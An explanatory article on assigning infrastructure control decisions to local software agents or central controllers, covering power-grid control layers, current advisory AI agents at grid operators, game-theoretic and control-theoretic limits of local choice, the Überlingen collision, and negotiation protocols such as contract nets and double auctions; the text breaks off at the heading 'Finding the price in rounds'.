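# Distributed and centralised control of critical infrastructure by software agents

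## How infrastructure is controlled, and what software agents would take over

Critical infrastructure means the networks that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, gas, road traffic and air traffic. Their equipment is spread across cities and continents and needs constant adjustment. Pumps start and stop, signals change, and generators raise and lower their output. People in control rooms do some of this work, but machines have done most of it for decades.

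A software agent is a program that observes part of an infrastructure system and acts on it without a person approving each action. An operator who wants to automate more work can use a single central controller, which receives data from the whole system and sends orders to all its parts. Or the operator can install many local agents, each in charge of one device, site or district, and let them settle conflicts by negotiation, exchanging offers, bids or prices to decide who does what. Both approaches require coordination, because what happens at one point of a network changes conditions at the others. *Agent-Based Control of Distributed Infrastructure Resources* (Phillips, Link and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of pipelines, where valves and pumps working against each other can contaminate the product, spill it or push the pressure past safe limits.

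### Layers of control in a power grid

Power lines store almost no energy, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. Engineers can detect a mismatch from the frequency of the alternating current, which should stay at 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down slightly and the frequency falls across the whole grid. Several layers of control keep the system in balance and protect its equipment, and they differ mainly in how fast they have to work.

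Protection is the fastest form of control. A protection relay measures current or voltage at one point and, if the reading indicates a danger to the equipment, opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second, before an order from a control room could arrive. But the current that had been flowing through the disconnected line shifts to other lines and may overload those too. The result can be a cascade, a chain of failures in which each one increases the load or stress on what remains.

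Over the next few seconds, devices at the power stations respond to the change in frequency. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids, calls this primary control. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) lists its components as governors on the generators, which change the power going into the turbines, and motors, which draw less power as they slow down. These responses are all local and automatic, as is much voltage control. For example, a capacitor bank, which raises the voltage on a neighbourhood line, can switch on and off according to the voltage at its own terminals.

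Primary control stops the frequency from falling further, and secondary control brings it back to normal. For secondary control, the decision moves to a control room, where a computer compares actual frequency and power flows with the plan and sends corrections to selected generators. Under NERC's *Reliability Standard BAL-005-1*, a balancing authority (the organisation that keeps supply and demand equal in one area) commits a severe violation if its systems collect these data less often than every six seconds. The correction takes minutes, according to the NERC definition in PS-Wiki's *Secondary Control* (2025), and human dispatchers add further adjustments. Tertiary control is slower still. NERC includes economic dispatch in it, which is the choice of which power stations should run, and how hard, to meet demand at the lowest cost.

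Planning looks ahead from a few hours to a few months. A power station must request permission to shut down for repairs. In much of the western United States, these requests go through a review that starts 90 to 120 days ahead and continues into real time, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. The same control room also handles emergencies, but these unfold slowly enough for people to respond. Once staff declare an insecure operating state, they have 30 minutes to correct it, according to *RC West 2026 Summer Readiness* (2026), a briefing from CAISO, the California grid operator that coordinates reliability in that region.

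The control room is much slower than a relay, partly because people work there and partly because a picture of the whole grid takes time to assemble. Hines, Hamilton and colleagues (2007), in *Integrated, Agent-Based, Real-time Control Systems for Transmission and Distribution Networks*, put the delay for state estimation alone, the calculation that turns scattered measurements into one consistent picture, at tens of seconds to minutes. Computers and communications have improved since then, but software agents are supposed to fill the same gap that the paper described, between fast devices with limited information and slow operators with a wide view of the grid.

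Utilities already fill some of it with automatic schemes that carry out a prepared response to a rare event. One in the western United States splits the grid in two if the main lines between California and Oregon disconnect. It acts across several states without human approval, but CAISO's operators decide when it should be live. If a single credible fault would trigger it, they have to reduce the power flows and disable it.

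### Who receives the data and who gives the orders

Phillips and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories simulated the power network of a military camp, which is small enough to show how the possible designs differ. The camp has four tents: headquarters, barracks, mess and hospital. Each tent has a generator, a critical load and a load that can wait, and a shared cable lets any generator supply any tent. In Sandia's demonstration, agents worked out together how to respond when a human operator asked to shut down one generator. If the generator at the mess instead failed without warning, the camp could respond in four ways.

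| Design | Who receives what | Who orders what | After the mess generator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | One controller receives readings from all four tents | The controller commands every generator and switch | It calculates new outputs for the other three generators and switches off the barracks' non-critical load |
| Hierarchical control | Each tent's agent measures its own tent; a supervising controller receives summaries | The supervisor sets limits; each agent acts freely within them | The supervisor cuts each tent's power allowance, and each agent picks what to switch off |
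| Distributed control | Each agent measures its own tent and receives messages from the other agents | No agent commands another; they agree | The mess agent requests power, the others offer what they can spare, and together they settle who goes without |
| Decentralised control | Each agent measures its own tent and receives no messages | Each agent commands only its own equipment | The frequency drops, the remaining generators raise their output, and non-critical loads disconnect below a set frequency |

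Decentralised control can work because the frequency is practically the same all along the cable, so every agent can detect a shortage without hearing from the others. An agent cannot tell from the frequency where the shortage began, or whether the hospital needs its second-priority load more than the barracks does, so it needs messages to find out.

Writers on the subject use these terms loosely. For example, Hines and colleagues call their design decentralised, but its agents constantly communicate with their neighbours, so it counts as distributed control under the table's definitions.

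Their design also shows how real systems mix the four. It puts an agent at every controllable device. In normal conditions, the agents coordinate with human and computerised operators. When a line overloads and there is no time for that, agents at the substations exchange data with their neighbours and try to agree on which customers to disconnect and which generators to adjust. They then act, measure again and repeat. On a local distribution circuit, one agent at the substation collects the data and commands the rest. If an agent in charge of a capacitor bank receives no command, it goes back to following its own voltage reading. Today's grid is also a mixture, with decentralised relays and governors at the bottom and central dispatch above them. A utility therefore chooses an architecture for each kind of decision, rather than one for the whole grid.

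### Three kinds of agent

People in the energy business mean different things by "agent". Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, an article from a German specialist publisher, contrasts two official usages. The German Energy Agency uses the word for specialised programs that exchange information and cooperate according to set rules. Germany's cybersecurity office defines an AI agent as software that is built around a language model and can act without a person confirming each step. A third kind falls between these two, and evidence about one kind does not automatically apply to another.

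An agent with fixed rules follows a procedure that an engineer wrote in advance and that people can read. The procedure may be a single line, such as opening a breaker when the current exceeds a certain level. It may also be complex. For example, the substation agents of Hines and colleagues solve an optimisation problem that weighs the cost of cutting off customers against the risk of leaving lines overloaded.

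A learned control policy also turns measurements into actions, but its rule comes from training instead of being written by a person. The training typically uses trial and error in a simulator or records of past operation. The policy's behaviour is hard to predict in conditions unlike the training data. RAND, the American research institute, warns that such a system could therefore make erratic decisions in a natural disaster.

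Agents built on language models are the newest kind. The model interprets a request, breaks it into steps and calls other programs to carry them out. It is trained to predict text, and nothing in that training makes its output obey the laws of physics. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* that a model can write a fluent plan for running power stations that violates the limits of the lines, and that its wrong numbers look no different from correct ones. They propose that the model organise the work, an established solver do the calculation, and the result be shown only if it passes a separate check. In their test on scheduling electric-car charging, a model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered as the version with a solver. A solver does not make an agent competent at every task, though. Another of their agents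 was given 39 cases in which the loss of equipment pushed a grid past its limits, and it fully repaired 17.

### What AI agents do on the grid in 2026

Most of the work that grid companies now give to language-model agents is desk work. The largest example is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generators out of service and another 200 for transmission equipment. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that built the software with CAISO, reports that its agents are in production and process the next day's 500 or so generation and transmission requests in under eight minutes each night. These figures come from the vendor. The agents compare each request with past outages, flag anomalies and write a report for the reviewers. Other agents answer questions about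 operating procedures or send alerts about critical outages. CAISO managers Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan agree with the vendor that operators make the final decision. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, written during the pilot, they call the agents' suggestions advisory.

Duke Energy, an American utility, uses agents for parts of its interconnection studies, which establish whether the grid can take a new power station. Amazon's cloud business, which supplies the agents, claims that preparing the data now takes hours instead of about two weeks (T&D World, *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*). Engineers direct the studies and make the final decisions. The French transmission operator RTE is at an earlier stage. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, connected a language model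 to RTE's simulation software and had it test whether a grid would survive the loss of a single line. A human expert approves the plan before the agent starts and checks results along the way. Picault and Goubet list reliability over long tasks and the tracing of results among the problems to solve before operational use.

Agents closer to the switches have even less freedom to act. GridCompanion, a control-room assistant from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, helps staff analyse faults and check grid data. The institute's *KI-Assistenz für die Netzleitwarte* (2026) names Munich's municipal utility as one of three pilot customers and describes a connection that can read from the control system but not write to it. In the United States, Siemens Energy leads a federally funded project on rerouting power by opening and closing switches in real time. POWER reports that the software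 will rank the options and operators will review each recommendation before any switch moves.

None of these language models opens a breaker or changes a generator's output on its own authority. Several of them are hardly agents by the definition at the start of this section, and Haufe concludes that GridCompanion, though called an agent, is in effect an assistant. Haufe's test is whether the software may only read data or may also change them. By that test, a language-model system in a pilot at a German distribution company is closer to an agent, although its task is more modest. It requests missing documents by itself and copies details from scanned plans into the planning records. Staff check its work, and a wrong entry in those records is easier to correct than a blackout.

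Most software that acts alone on physical equipment is of older kinds, such as relays, governors and secondary control. RAND also describes AI systems that adjust the heating and cooling of commercial buildings, shift consumption to cheaper hours or steer wind turbines, and reports that grid operators have begun using AI to isolate faults. Outsiders cannot easily tell how common this is, which is one reason New York's utility regulator voted in September 2026 to make utilities report on their use of AI twice a year (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026).

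### The rival claims

The case for going further, and for doing it with many local agents, rests on four claims. One concerns design diversity, the use of components built differently. If the agents come from different makers or work by different methods, a single flaw should not disable them all, whereas a central controller has one design and shares its flaws with the whole network. Advocates also expect better inspectability, meaning that a person can more easily find out what an agent will do and why it did what it did. A program that runs one substation has a narrow task and few inputs, and engineers can record the messages it exchanges. (Eric Drexler's open agency model applies a similar idea to AI in general.)

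The oldest claim, argued by Phillips and colleagues, is that widely distributed operation would be more robust and would fail more gracefully. In the equipment, it takes more separate failures to knock out a given amount of power from many small generators than from a few large ones. Local agents are supposed to extend this failure isolation to the software, so that a fault in one part does not disable the others. Negotiation is supposed to coordinate the agents without anyone in command, which is attractive where the equipment belongs to several owners, none of whom wants to hand the controls to another. Hines and colleagues would add speed, since an agent at the substation can act before a distant control room has gathered its data.

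Supporters of a single controller argue that it can take the whole system into account. Devices that act only on local information cannot in general guarantee a good result for the system, as Hines and colleagues concede. In their simulations of 100 large cascades, substation agents cut the average blackout by nearly a factor of ten, but a hypothetical controller with perfect knowledge of the grid did slightly better.

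A central controller can also compute an answer and send it out without bargaining, while agents have to find one another, exchange proposals and agree. Phillips and colleagues expected their agents to take tens of seconds to several minutes to reconfigure a small network, and ruled them out for the fastest control tasks.

The remaining claim is that a single controller gives engineers and regulators one program to test and one set of records to read after an accident. This conflicts with the claim that local agents are easier to inspect. A local agent may be simple enough to understand completely, but the network's behaviour depends on how hundreds of agents respond to one another, and engineers can't learn that from any single agent's code.

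## Deciding which decisions to make locally and which centrally

Anyone who automates a network must assign each decision to a local agent, a central controller, or a local agent that works within limits set by the central controller. In most cases, the choice depends on how quickly the decision must be made, how strongly it affects other parts of the network, who owns the data, and whether one computer can solve the whole problem in time.

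Speed comes first, because some decisions are needed too quickly to be made centrally. A central computer has to receive measurements, work out an answer and send orders back. If the equipment would burn out before the orders arrived, the decision has to be local. The calculation often takes longer than the messages. A signal can cross a country in milliseconds, but a control room needs far longer to assemble its picture of the whole grid.

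The effect on other parts is harder to judge. *Decentralization/centralization in controlling the Internet and the power grid* (Paganini, 2023) gives the home thermostat as the easy case. One home's heating hardly affects the next, so each thermostat can work independently, and a broken one harms only its own house. Where the parts affect one another strongly, an agent with only local information performs worse and is harder to design. Engineers can measure these effects in a simulator by changing one agent's output and recording how much the other agents' readings change.

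Who owns the data matters when the equipment belongs to many people, but not when one company owns all of it. A controller that schedules home batteries and electric cars needs to know how full each battery is and what its owner would accept. Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera (2026), in *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation*, treat this disclosure as a main objection to central control of small energy devices. Sometimes the controller needs only a summary, such as how much power a building could give up over the next hour.

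The remaining consideration is how much computation central control requires. The San Francisco Bay Area has more than 20 million points that a grid controller could adjust, according to *From the Bottom Up* (O'Neil, 2022), an article from the American laboratory NREL. One NREL researcher wanted a new solution every second, but the team was then simulating a few hundred points on the laboratory's high-performance computer. NREL planned to divide the grid into cells that each solve their own problem and coordinate with other cells. Choosing the output of large power stations is a much smaller task, and Paganini considers central optimisation necessary for it because the flows on all the lines depend on one another.

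The answers often conflict, but some matter more than others. The centre can't avoid communication delays, but it can deal with strong coupling in advance by setting the limits within which local agents act. So a fast decision with wide effects goes to a local agent with centrally chosen settings. A slow decision with wide effects goes to the centre if it can get the data and finish the calculation, and otherwise to agents that negotiate with each other. A decision that hardly affects anyone else can stay local.

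### Three decisions on a power grid

| | Tripping an overloaded line | Sharing a feeder's capacity | Restarting after a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | A fraction of a second for a short circuit, minutes for a moderate overload | Minutes | Minutes for each step, hours for the whole |
| Effect on other parts | Strong, because the current moves to other lines | Strong along the feeder, usually weak beyond it | Strong throughout the restored area |
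| Who has the data | The relay has its own reading, the grid operator has the rest | Customers know their needs, the utility knows the limit | Grid operator, power stations and local utilities |
| Can one computer solve it in time? | Only for a slow overload | Yes for one feeder, doubtful for a whole region | Yes, with plans prepared beforehand |
| Where to put it | Local relay with central settings | Agents on the feeder, under a limit from the utility | Central sequence with local protection |

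During a short circuit, a relay must decide locally whether to trip a line because there is no time to consult a control room. A moderately overloaded line heats up over minutes, which gives a control room time to move generation elsewhere and keep the line in service. A relay that trips too early leaves no time for this and pushes the current onto neighbouring lines. Engineers therefore have to calculate the relay's settings from a model of the whole network and recalculate them when the network changes. The scheme that splits the western grid divides local and central decisions in the same way, with operators in California arming and disarming it.

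A feeder is the line that supplies a neighbourhood with electricity, and it can carry only a limited load. Suppose it has 40 kilowatts to spare and ten cars each need to charge at seven. A charger's own readings don't show which neighbour has to leave at six in the morning. The owners know, and the utility doesn't need to, as long as the cars draw less than 40 kilowatts in total. An agent for the feeder can collect requests and divide the power, or the chargers can divide it through prices. Paganini adds that neighbourhood lines branch like a tree, which makes them simpler to manage locally than the meshed network above them. Local control would need to be reconsidered if thousands of feeders all responded to the same regional price, because the effects would spread beyond each feeder.

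The best case for central authority is restarting a grid after a blackout. Most power stations need outside electricity to run their pumps and fans, so operators start with the few that don't, such as some hydroelectric plants, and use them to energise a line to the next station. They reconnect customers in small blocks, so that demand doesn't exceed what the generators can supply, and then join the restored areas. Two areas must match in frequency, voltage and phase when they are connected. An agent that reconnected its district as soon as the voltage returned could bring down everything that others had restored. But telecommunications also need electricity, so the centre may be unable to reach the power stations, and they also need instructions for starting without central direction.

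### What local choice costs when interests differ

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest case of the damage in 1920, with two roads between the same two places. One always takes an hour. The other takes a fraction of an hour equal to the fraction of drivers on it, so it takes half an hour if half of them use it and an hour if they all do. The second road is never slower than the first, so selfish drivers all take it and everyone spends an hour.

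If a share *x* of the drivers takes the second road, the average time in hours is (1 − *x*) · 1 + *x* · *x*, which is lowest when *x* is one half. Half the drivers then spend an hour and half spend 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. Nobody is worse off than before, but this split won't last without intervention, because anyone on the slow road can save half an hour by switching.

The price of anarchy is the total cost when each participant makes the best choice for itself, divided by the lowest possible total cost. In Pigou's example it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Roughgarden (2007) proves in *Routing Games* that it is at most 4/3 in a network of any size, if delays rise in a straight line with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of that traffic.

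Neither condition is safe to assume for infrastructure. Delays tend to climb steeply near full capacity. If the time on Pigou's second road grows with the fourth power of its traffic, the ratio is about 2.15, and it grows without limit as the curve gets steeper. Large participants also do more damage. Roughgarden gives an example with four participants and straight-line delays in which selfish choice can make the total delay 2.5 times the optimum, and another in which two participants of unequal size never reach a stable choice of routes.

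Extra capacity can make a network perform worse. In a road network that Dietrich Braess described in 1968, traffic divides evenly between two routes and every trip takes 3/2 units of time. Adding a shortcut that takes no time to cross draws all the drivers onto the same two congested stretches, and every trip then takes 2 units. Paganini warns that power networks can show similar paradoxes.

Charging each road's users for the delay they cause others remedies this without a central controller choosing anyone's route. On Pigou's second road, the charge adds *x* to a driver's delay of *x*, and the total of 2*x* equals the delay on the first road when half the drivers use each. Each road's charge depends only on that road's traffic and delay curve. A utility that owns all its agents can add the same term to their objectives instead of charging them.

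### What local choice costs when interests agree

Agents that share a goal can still do badly because each has seen only part of the system. Hans Witsenhausen published the standard demonstration in 1968. Two controllers act in turn to bring a quantity to zero, such as the deviation of a pressure from its target. The first measures the deviation exactly, but every correction it makes adds to a shared penalty. The second can make corrections without penalty, but its sensor is noisy and it doesn't receive the first controller's reading. Any deviation left at the end also adds to the penalty.

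For a single controller with this kind of cost and bell-shaped random errors, the best rule makes the correction proportional to the reading. Witsenhausen showed that separate controllers can do better with a rule that isn't proportional. The first controller pushes the deviation to one of a few widely spaced values, which may not be near zero. This also signals the value to the second controller, which can identify it despite the noise and cancel it.

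The gain can be large. In the usual numerical example, the deviation is typically five times the sensor noise, and the first controller's penalty is 0.04 times the square of its correction. The best proportional rules give an average total penalty of 0.96. Moving every deviation to +5 or −5, whichever is nearer, reduces that to about 0.40.

Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, worked out exactly when the proportional rule is best. The rule is always best if the typical deviation is no more than half the sensor noise. Above that, it is best only if the first controller's corrections are penalised heavily enough. Where it isn't best, no formula built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms can describe the exact optimum, although simpler rules may come close. Decades of work had failed to find such a formula, even though the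 problem involves only two agents and one number.

A communication link removes the difficulty. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, study longer chains, where each controller in the middle has to decode its predecessor's signal and send a new one with the same action. If later controllers also receive the earlier readings, and only the last deviation counts, the penalty the controllers are trying to minimise falls to zero. An engineer should therefore check whether agents can share their readings in time before looking for a rule that lets them act without sharing.

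Computer scientists have also measured how hard it is to calculate the best rules. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) consider a planner that knows how the system behaves and has to plan a fixed number of steps, with chance affecting the outcome. For one controller with a partial view, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem. For two or more agents that each see only their own observations, it is NEXP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that no fast general method exists for separate agents, and that an exact method would most likely need doubly exponential time in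 the worst case.

The jump occurs because the agents can't see each other's observations. A single controller can summarise everything it has observed as one set of probabilities about the state of the system. A separate agent needs an action for every sequence of observations it might make, and those actions have to fit what the other agents will do based on their own observations. The proof expresses this problem as a tiling puzzle. Each of two agents learns one position on a huge board and names a tile for it, and the two tiles must be compatible. The agents can be sure of success only if they have agreed on a tiling of the whole board beforehand.

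This result covers only exact optima in the worst case and plans that one computer prepares in advance, so local agents may still run very fast once they have their rules. Planning for one central controller with incomplete measurements is probably intractable in the worst case too, and engineers use approximations for both kinds of planning. But there is no general method for turning a good central plan into equally good separate ones. A supplier who promises optimal behaviour from separate agents should be able to name the special feature that makes it possible, such as weak coupling or shared measurements.

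### Local discretion and central authority

The sociologist Charles Perrow came to a related dilemma by studying accidents, starting with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Normal Accidents* is about systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. Small failures in these systems combine in ways that no designer foresaw, and because there is little slack and no room for delay, a failure spreads before anyone understands it.

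Perrow argues that tightly coupled systems require central decisions, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation has a complete view. He argues that complex systems require local decisions, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. He thinks it is difficult, perhaps impossible, for a system to be centralised and decentralised at once. A power grid is certainly tightly coupled, since it stores almost no energy that could absorb a mistake.

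Perrow's view of speed is compatible with the rule that fast decisions belong with local agents, although they seem opposed, if only the choice of response has to be central and it is made before the event. A relay acts alone but has no discretion, because an engineer with a model of the whole network chose its settings. Choosing the settings in advance deals with the coupling but not the complexity, because fixed settings can't cover a situation that the engineer never imagined.

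Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that Perrow is too pessimistic, because designers can often remove the coupling and the complexity instead of accepting them. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors with few and carefully limited handovers, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. This slack makes the system less efficient because it leaves capacity unused.

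Dulac and colleagues also discuss the aircraft carrier, a favourite example of researchers who believe that an organisation can make decisions both centrally and locally. Carriers have a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. However, that authority doesn't extend to ordering a landing, and the conditions for using it are simple. Dulac and colleagues warn that uncoordinated local decisions have led to accidents in tightly coupled systems. They cite the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, where the people who decided on ship design, cargo and timetables didn't know how their choices would combine.

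One-way authority is still useful for software agents when one direction is safe. An aircraft that aborts its landing can usually fly round and try again, and a charging agent can always cut its own load with little risk to others. Opening a breaker on a major line is riskier because the current shifts to other lines and can overload them.

### Agents that learn their own rules

Agents might learn to handle situations that engineers can't foresee. In *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, Ding and Pournaras (2026) argue for agents that learn locally by trial and error, with no central trainer. Their main example is a city's traffic signals. Each junction observes its own queues and waiting times, adjusts its signal rules to shorten them, and sends its neighbours summaries of what it has learned. The other junctions keep working if one fails.

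The more common method trains the agents together in one place and then lets them act locally. Ding and Pournaras object that this training needs data from the whole system, which infrastructure owners may be unable or unwilling to pool. They also expect that agents will adapt better after a disruption if they keep learning, because a blocked junction changes the traffic that reaches all the junctions around it.

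They concede that two problems stand in the way. One is communication, since agents need it for learning as well as for acting, and links may be slow or fail. The other is credit assignment, working out how much each agent's action contributed to a result. If a queue at one junction won't shrink, that junction's signal timing may be wrong, the junction upstream may be releasing too many cars, or the road downstream may be full. An agent that guesses wrongly will reinforce the wrong behaviour. It may also learn to empty its own queue by sending too many cars to the next junction, which is Pigou's problem again. A central trainer with every agent's data can estimate what would have happened if one agent had acted differently, while a local learner has to infer this from partial data.

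Ding and Pournaras propose that agents consider only neighbours that could physically have caused the result, and exchange enough information to estimate how much each one contributed. Their paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

Salazar-Peña and colleagues compared central control, central training with local action, and fully local learning in a simulated energy market on a standard 34-node test feeder, using three learning algorithms for each. The best fully local version reached 91.7 per cent of the central benchmark's coordination score, and its balance of supply and demand had 31 per cent less variance than under central training with local action. However, another algorithm that did well with central training failed when the agents learned alone. The agents didn't negotiate, but each received indicators for the whole system, such as congestion and reputation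 scores, which helped with credit assignment. Someone has to calculate and distribute those indicators. The result supports local learning with shared indicators, but only in a simulation of one small feeder.

### Settling who has the last word

Once local agents and a central authority can both direct the same equipment, their instructions will at some point conflict. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. When two aircraft have it, their units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS isn't quite a software agent, because pilots carry out its orders, but the conflict between local and central instructions would be the same if it were.

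*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision. At 21:34:49 the controller in Zurich, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, as the controller was finishing the message, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew had just begun their descent. One pilot pointed out the order to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the TCAS orders, repeated the instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and reported this to Zurich at 21:35:19. Thirteen seconds later the two aircraft collided, both still descending, and all 71 people on board died.

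The onboard units had found a workable solution, but the collision happened because one crew followed it and the other followed the controller. The BFU also blamed the Swiss air traffic company, which had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while a colleague rested.

The rules at the time didn't settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) reports that American regulations required pilots to follow TCAS, while International Civil Aviation Organization rules did not cover such a conflict. The Boeing's pilots held American licences and the Tupolev's held Russian ones. The BFU called the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that national regulators and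 equipment makers had interpreted them differently.

There had been warnings. Albright describes a near miss over Japan in January 2001, when a trainee controller contradicted TCAS and two airliners carrying 677 people passed within 35 feet of each other. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, was already preparing a bulletin on crews who had responded wrongly to TCAS, including a case in which a controller's instruction was the opposite of the TCAS order. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002), published in July 2002, advised all crews to follow TCAS.

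The BFU concluded that the only allowable procedure was for pilots to obey TCAS at once and then tell the controller. Checking with the ground first could use up the time left to avoid a collision. ICAO's procedures now require pilots to follow TCAS even when it contradicts a controller's instruction. A controller who learns of a TCAS order must stop directing that aircraft until the crew report that the conflict is over.

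Software agents need a rule as complete as aviation's for every piece of equipment that more than one of them can command. The rule must state who has priority, what events start and end that priority, and what the other side must do in the meantime. The local side has priority in aviation because it has fresher data and only seconds to act, but the order will differ for other decisions. On a feeder, the relay should have priority over the agent that allocates capacity, and that agent should have priority over the individual chargers. After a blackout, no local agent should reconnect its district until the control room or the prepared restart plan allows it.

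## Coordinating local agents by negotiation

When a feeder has 40 kilowatts to spare and ten cars together request 70, the chargers' agents have to decide which cars wait. They can do this in several ways. In a contract net, one agent announces a task and chooses among the offers it receives. In a double auction, buyers and sellers send bids to an auctioneer agent, which calculates the clearing price at which the accepted bids match the available supply or capacity. In price iteration, a coordinator announces a trial price, each agent reports how much it would take, and the coordinator adjusts the price until the total fits.

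### The contract net

The contract net works like a company putting a job out to tender. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed it for networks of computers that divide a large problem among themselves. The agent with a task to give away acts as its manager, and the negotiation has four steps:

1. The manager announces the task. The announcement describes the job briefly and states who is eligible, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes.
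2. Each eligible agent ranks the announcement against others it has received. If it is free, it bids on the one that suits it best.
3. The manager ranks the bids and awards the task. It doesn't have to wait for the deadline if a good enough bid arrives early.
4. The contractor does the work and reports the result. It may also split the job and become the manager of the parts.

In Smith's example, a simulated network of computers maps vehicle traffic. Some of the computers can process signals but have no sensors, and others have sensors but little processing power. Each sensor computer bids to the nearest manager to keep communication easy, while each manager picks bidders that cover its area with a good mix of sensors. Bidders and managers can therefore use different criteria, and no computer needs information about the whole network. If a chosen bidder fails, its manager can announce the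 task again.

Bids in Smith's version are binding, and an agent that wins several tasks queues them. Queuing works for computers, but a battery that has offered the same energy to two managers can deliver it only once. A version for the grid has to either reserve energy for every open bid or let agents refuse an award, which adds at least one message to every contract.

The standards body FIPA (2002) later published a version of the contract net protocol with explicit refusals and rejections. Late proposals are rejected automatically, and a contractor that can't finish must send a failure message. The standard explicitly leaves out several practical problems, including the effects of cancelling an action and of a negotiation that ends unexpectedly, so anyone who uses it for infrastructure has to work these out.

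Smith recommends the contract net for tasks that divide into fairly independent parts. Finding a backup supply for one hospital is such a task, but sharing a feeder isn't, because each kilowatt awarded to one agent leaves less for the others. A manager that awards capacity as requests arrive may have none left for the most urgent one.

*EnergyTwin* (Muszynski, Walużenicz and colleagues, 2025) simulates the contract net on a university campus's small grid. An aggregator agent calls for offers when local energy runs short, and agents for the battery and the outside grid reply. In one version of the two-week simulation, the aggregator only reacted to the current shortage or surplus. In the other, it began forecasting after the first week and calculated a plan before asking for offers. In the second week, forecasting raised the battery's average charge from 19 to 62 per cent, though the battery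 also went through more charging cycles. The result supports planning ahead, but it does not show that negotiation is better than central control, because the aggregator calculated the plan centrally.

### The double auction

A double auction suits a resource that many devices share. Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues (2007) describe one in *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects* that cleared every five minutes in a trial on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State. Each buyer's agent submitted the amount of power it expected to use and the price above which it would wait. Sellers submitted the amount they could supply and the lowest price they would accept.

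The auctioneer sorted the buyers from the highest bid down and the sellers from the lowest offer up, adding up the kilowatts as it went. The clearing price was where the two lists crossed. Only devices that had bid more than this price could run for the next five minutes. Lights, refrigerators and other loads that couldn't respond entered the auction at $9,999, which counted as infinity.

The feeder took part as a seller, offering power up to its limit at roughly the wholesale price, so everyone paid that price while demand stayed below the limit. Once demand reached the limit, the price rose until enough devices stopped buying. If it rose far enough to pay for starting a local generator, the generator met the additional demand and the price levelled off again.

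The agents calculated their own bids. A homeowner chose a preferred temperature and a comfort setting, and the agent for an air conditioner then used this formula:

bid = average price + (room temperature − preferred temperature) × *k* × *σ* ÷ (highest allowed temperature − preferred temperature)

The average price and its standard deviation *σ* came from the previous 24 hours, and *k* came from the comfort setting. Suppose the average is $75 per megawatt-hour, *σ* is $25 and *k* is 2. The owner prefers 22°C and allows up to 26°C. If the room is at 24°C, the agent bids $100. If the market then clears at $90, the agent uses the formula in reverse to set a new target of 23.2°C. The room is warmer than that, so the air conditioner runs. At a clearing price of $110, the target would be 24.8°C and the air conditioner would not run.

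The water heaters' agents had no temperature reading to base a bid on, so they didn't bid. Instead, they switched the heaters off at random, with a probability that increased as the price rose above its average.

### Three agents on one feeder

A small example shows why a price can coordinate agents without a central controller. Three agents share a feeder that can carry 15 kilowatts. They value *x* kilowatts at 10*x* − *x*²/2, 8*x* − *x*²/2 and 6*x* − *x*²/2. For the first agent, a little more power is worth 10 − *x* per kilowatt, which falls as the agent takes more. At a price *p* per kilowatt, the agent gains by taking more until 10 − *x* equals *p*, so it asks for 10 − *p*. The others ask for 8 − *p* and 6 − *p*.

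Total demand is therefore 24 − 3*p*. It equals 15 when the price is 3, and the agents receive 7, 5 and 3 kilowatts.

A central optimiser with all three formulas would choose the same shares. It would move power from any agent that valued the next kilowatt less to one that valued it more, and stop when all three valued it equally. With shares of 7, 5 and 3 kilowatts, each agent values the next kilowatt at 3. The total value is 86.5, compared with 82.5 if each agent got 5 kilowatts. The price has the same effect as the charge on Pigou's congested road, because it makes each agent take account of the capacity it uses.

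If the agents send their whole demand formulas, an auctioneer can add them up and find the price in a single round.

### Finding the price in rounds

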